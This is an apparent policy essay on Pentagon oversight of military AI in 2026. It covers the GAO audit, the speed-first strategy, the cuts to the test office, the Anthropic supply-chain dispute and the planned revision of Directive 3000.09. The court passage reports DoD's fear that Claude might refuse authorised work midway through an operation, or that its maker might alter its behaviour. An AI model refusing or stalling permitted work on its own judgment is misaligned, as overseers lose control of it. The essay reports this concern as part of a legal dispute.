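A rule that requires a commander to get permission before lifting a drone's time limit has little effect if nobody checks. On 14 October 2026 GAO published an audit of how DoD carries out its responsible AI policy. The auditors surveyed officials in ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance data or support tactical decisions.

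NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported the main answers:

| Question | Answers from ten officials |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements match the six responsible AI tenets? | Four said they did not |
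| Will anyone monitor the system continuously after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine yes |

The second answer is the most worrying for testers, because a project can pass every test without anyone considering the tenets if its requirements leave them out. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close on their own. Most officials had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

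The first answer is harder to interpret. Any system used in war carries some operational risk, so the four officials who had found none may not have looked for it, and the six who had identified risks may have been running the better projects.

### What ten projects can show

GAO warned that its survey results cannot be generalised to the rest of the department. The sample was not random, since each organisation reported on one project. Even if the auditors had drawn ten projects at random from a very large number, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%, and three out of ten with 7% to 65%. Ten projects are also less than 3% of the 378 AI uses that DoD had counted by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher.

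GAO's survey was small, but the four exceptions it found would be enough to refute a claim that DoD writes its tenets into the requirements of every AI project. The survey also shows that respondents can answer "don't know" to a question about monitoring, though someone in charge of a project should know the answer.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, although GAO kept its project summaries current until March 2026. The answers predate the strategy DoD adopted in January 2026, which puts speed first. They describe how well officials followed the tenets while the department was still officially promoting them, and don't show the new strategy's effects.

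GAO's findings about DoD's central offices do not depend on the sample. In 2023, DoD authorised ten posts, including one for an ethicist, in the CDAO division that runs responsible AI. By February 2026, CDAO had filled three, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being reorganised. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 implementation plan were unfinished. The working council that was supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit.

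According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny, officials in four organisations had problems during those months that they thought the council could have helped with. A Marine Corps official reported that responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where much of the work on targeting takes place. The Air Force mentioned suppliers that gave it too little information about their models' data and algorithms.

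DoD has also moved CDAO down the hierarchy. Since August 2025, the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. A dispute about whether a system is ready may now have to pass through an official whose main job is developing new technology.

GAO recommended that DoD write a charter for the council and solve the staff shortage. DoD agreed to both in an email but had done neither by 22 October. GAO can put public pressure on DoD but cannot order it to act. Czyz told NPR that DoD had set out the tenets in a memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction.

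### The strategy memo of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* replaced much of the earlier policy's emphasis with a call for an "AI-first" force on a wartime footing. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow experiments and fielding, alongside rules on data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and ordered the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

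Some of these obstacles are real. A security approval that takes a year can leave soldiers using a model several generations old, and offices sometimes repeat one another's tests. A board could remove the repeated tests without harm. But someone in a hurry can mistake a necessary test for a duplicate, and a board whose purpose is to remove barriers has no obvious reason to defend either.

The word "non-statutory" puts some rules beyond the board's reach but leaves out most of those that deal specifically with AI.

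| Rule | Where it comes from | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ethical Principles and the six tenets | DoD memos | DoD's leaders |
| Manual on operational testing of AI | DoD policy | DoD's leaders, and probably the board |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | Statute | Congress |
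| Notifying Congress of waivers | Statute | Congress |
| Protection of civilians | The law of war | Nobody in DoD |

The statute on major weapons is the strongest testing rule, but it applies only to expensive programmes such as fighters and warships. Much military AI consists of software updates, commercial services and cheap drones, which may never cost enough to count as major. A new model for an existing targeting system could therefore change which buildings an army attacks without undergoing the test the statute requires.

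Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into AI contracts, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful uses. GAO reports that responsible AI is now supposed to rely on models "free from usage policy constraints". The clause is formally compatible with the 2020 principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", because the principle concerns what DoD has tested a model for rather than what the contract permits. But officials who have bought the right to use a model for any lawful purpose have less reason to write down what they need it for, and testers need that description before they can start.

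Hegseth justified all this by arguing that delay is more dangerous than error. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he complained about committees that take months or years and called military AI a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" could mean two things here. AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, while officials use it for agreement between offices. Fielding a drone before every committee has agreed is different from fielding one that may pursue the wrong goal. Hegseth gave no figures for either risk, so his statement is a judgement about priorities.

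### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The five principles appear to still be in force. GAO's report describes DoD's responsible AI policy, in the present tense, as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles", and lists the principles among CDAO's responsibilities. DoD read the report before publication and raised no objection. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the principles also remain a condition of approval for weapons that go through senior review.

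The January memo changed the policy around the principles. According to EconoTimes, Hegseth directed CDAO to bring existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. Where the toolkit or other guidance conflicts with the demand for speed, speed is therefore supposed to take priority. The memo also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI. That criterion concerns political slant in a model's answers, so a model could fully meet it and still fail to detect any tanks in fog.

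A project office can still cite the principles when it asks for time to test, but it has fewer people to call on for support. DoD could weaken the principles without repealing them by leaving seven posts empty and giving other instructions more weight.

### Half of the test office

DoD had already reduced its independent testing. On 28 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that oversees operational testing, to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior executive). DoD expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each post removed, so most of the expected saving must have come from something other than salaries, such as contracts for outside analysis.

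Hegseth argued that much of the office's work duplicated what others did and wasn't required by law. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller office doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests.

The staff cut does leave fewer people whose careers do not depend on the system passing. The service that runs a test usually also wants to buy the weapon. An outsider can help by noticing that all 300 trials took place in clear air, or that the developers had already seen the test images. This takes time and specialist knowledge, and DOT&E officials admitted in 2022 and 2023 that they lacked proven methods for testing AI. The office published its manual on the subject in December 2024, five months before it lost half its staff. Congress requires DoD to have the office, but the secretary can decide how many people work there, as the cut showed.

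No public count exists of the tests that the cut prevented or the faults that it let through. Such a count would be hard to make because an office does not learn about flaws in test plans it never examines.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also impose rules through its contract. Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with DoD in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The "any lawful use" clause would have removed both restrictions. Neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons.

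Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the main events as the appeals court described them:

- On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the clause.
- On 26 February, Anthropic refused.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in DoD systems was a significant supply chain risk. Anthropic received the notice by email the next day.
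- On 6 March, DoD's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the deadline, while Claude was running inside the Maven targeting system. DoD can point out that it depended in wartime on a supplier that disagreed with it about how to use the product, and the supplier can point out that DoD was relying on the product in combat just before declaring it a risk.

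DoD argues that the government should decide how to fight, within the law, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. It also worried that a model would be unreliable if its supplier could change how it behaves or if it could refuse an order halfway through an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this second argument, writing for the appeals court majority that DoD "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model doing work that DoD considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026).

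Anthropic's case on weapons was partly about testing. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. On surveillance, the company objected to the use itself, not to the models' reliability. In court, it argued that DoD had not shown that the company acted out of hostility or bad motive, and that disagreeing over contract terms is not sabotage. It also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

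The two courts that have ruled so far reached opposite results because DoD had relied on two different laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that DoD had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's views on AI. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which DoD had made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

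The court had not decided that request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In the meantime, DoD can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work.

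The removal took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended at the beginning of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that officials were still moving classified work to other models. Each move creates work for testers, because results for one language model are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform. Staff who had learned where Claude made mistakes would have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and some would have to do so during a war.

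If the ruling stands, suppliers will have little power to restrict military use. They can still decline to sell, but the designation shows that they may lose other business if they do. Some people will welcome this, because a company's terms are a poor substitute for public law. Nobody elected the company, its terms apply only to its own products, and it can change them whenever it likes. However, the clause that replaced those terms contains no requirement on reliability, so DoD's own rules now determine how well a lawful weapon must work before it can be used.

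### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the most important of those rules, is due to change. In June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave DoD 90 days to update the directive.

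The deadline passed in early September. No new text appears to be public as of early December, so nobody outside the government can tell whether DoD has changed the rules on testing, senior review or waivers. DoD may simply be late, as it was with its 2022 plan for responsible AI, which it published eight months after the date Kathleen Hicks had set. Under a law passed in 2023, DoD must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so members may see a revision before the public does. The 2023 text applies until a revision takes effect.

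Small edits to the 2023 text could weaken it a great deal. Its requirement that weapons work despite an adaptive enemy's countermeasures is the clearest duty to test robustness in DoD's published policy, and DoD could remove it by deleting one phrase. Fewer weapons would go through senior review if DoD widened the exemptions for weapons that "defend" something, or let a military service approve updates itself when a model's targets or surroundings change.

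Other edits would make the directive stricter or clearer. DoD could define "substantially differ" so that developers would know when a retrained model needs a new review. It could also say how long an operator's selection of a group of tanks remains valid after the tanks scatter. Just Security argued in July that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul, because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The definitions in a new text are worth reading first, since vague ones make it easier to avoid a review.

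DoD will soon have an organisation with a strong interest in the answer. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the department's work on drones. Two months later, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo that sets a target for it to start operating by October 2027. A single command could improve testing, for example by sharing ranges and keeping one library of failures. But it will also be under pressure to show results quickly, and it will want many weapons approved at once.

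### What Congress can add

Congress has mostly asked for information. A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires DoD to notify Congress when the deputy secretary waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon, and an earlier law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law gives Congress a veto, but members can respond to problems by holding hearings or cutting a programme's funding.

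The duty to report waivers has a gap because it applies only when DoD waives a review that the directive would otherwise require. A weapon that its service classifies as semi-autonomous usually needs no review and so no waiver. If DoD rewrote the directive so that fewer weapons needed a review, the number of waivers would fall and Congress would hear less, even if senior officials were examining fewer weapons. Congress would learn much more from a count of the weapons reviewed alongside a count of those that services judged exempt.

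The proposed HALO Act would write the AI principles and a robustness requirement into law. The main effect would be that DoD would need Congress to change the principles. The board that Hegseth created can waive only non-statutory requirements, while a future secretary could quickly replace a memo.

"Appropriate levels of judgment" is so vague that it would be as hard to violate in a statute as it is in a memo, and courts are usually reluctant to second-guess military decisions. The robustness requirement could be more useful, depending on its wording. If the law only required systems to be "robust", each programme could choose its own standard. But an auditor could check compliance with a duty to test every targeting system in the weather, terrain and jamming expected in its declared use, and to report the results for each condition separately. That duty would also restore the idea that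 DoD's lawyers removed from the reliable principle in 2020.

Congress usually passes such rules through the annual defence authorization bill, because it has to take up that bill every year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 bill on 4 June 2026, after arguments about the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

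A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), had appeared by 8 December. It refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the House and the Senate. It had no bill number yet, so it was still a proposal. One section covers standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. These are among the easier autonomous weapons to justify, since their targets are machines and arrive too fast for a person to consider each one. The weapons could still hit a friendly drone or drop debris on a town, so the standards would need to cover more than the number of enemy drones destroyed.

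### Does testing cost lives or save them?

People on both sides of the argument over testing want fewer deaths, and each side is right about some systems. Suppose a new gun for shooting down drones would save four soldiers a month. If a test delays it by two months, eight soldiers will die whom it would have saved. Nobody will hold an inquiry into those deaths, because a weapon's accident record doesn't include soldiers who died for lack of it. The enemy also keeps improving during the test.

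Developers also learn things from field use that they cannot learn on a test range. Maven's suppliers needed images from the war in Ukraine to retrain models that had failed in snow. On this view, a mediocre system that reaches soldiers early and improves every month will soon be better than a good one still waiting for approval. The system should also be judged against the current method, which may be a tired person with binoculars.

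The case for testing starts with the fact that the first victims of a bad weapon are often on the side that fired it. In 2003, friendly fire from the Patriot system killed three airmen, and the firing ban that followed left the system largely unusable. A rushed system can therefore take longer to reach full use than one that was tested for longer. Soldiers also care about testing. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser when they heard that it had been extensively tested. DoD's responsible AI policy is based on the idea that people adopt tools sooner if they have reason to trust them.

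A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *b* be the lives a system would save each month, and *t* the length of the test in months. Let *p* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *d* the chance that the test finds it, and *H* the number of deaths the fault would cause before anyone corrected it. If a fault takes no extra time to repair, testing saves more lives than it costs when

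*p* × *d* × *H* > *b* × *t*

For the drone gun, *b* = 4. If there is a one-in-five chance of a fault that would kill 40 people, a two-month test that finds three-quarters of such faults would save six lives on average, but the delay would lead to eight deaths, so Hegseth's argument holds. A two-week test that finds half of them would save four lives on average and lead to two deaths, which makes it better than the longer test or no test.

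| Situation | Lives saved by testing | Lives lost to delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month test during a war | 6 | 8 | Field it without this test |
| Two-week test during a war | 4 | 2 | Test |
| Two-month test in peacetime | 6 | 0 | Test |
| Two-week test during a war, with monitoring that stops the fault after 8 deaths | 0.8 | 2 | Field it and monitor |

The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about any real weapon, but the example illustrates why a single rule for all systems works badly. In peacetime a delay causes few deaths at first, though it may leave an army less prepared if war comes. For software that recommends targets from an old database, *b* may be small and *H* very large. The calculation also depends on whose deaths are counted. A faster system mainly protects the soldiers who use it, while its mistakes may kill civilians, as at the school in Minab.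 An official who leaves out civilian deaths will nearly always find that testing takes too long.

The strongest argument for speed, in the last row of the table, is that fielding a system early is safe enough because someone is watching it and can stop it. That requires logs, people to read them and a working off switch. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether their systems would have continuous monitoring. DoD can defend shorter tests if it spends more on monitoring, but so far it has cut the test office and left most of its responsible AI posts empty.
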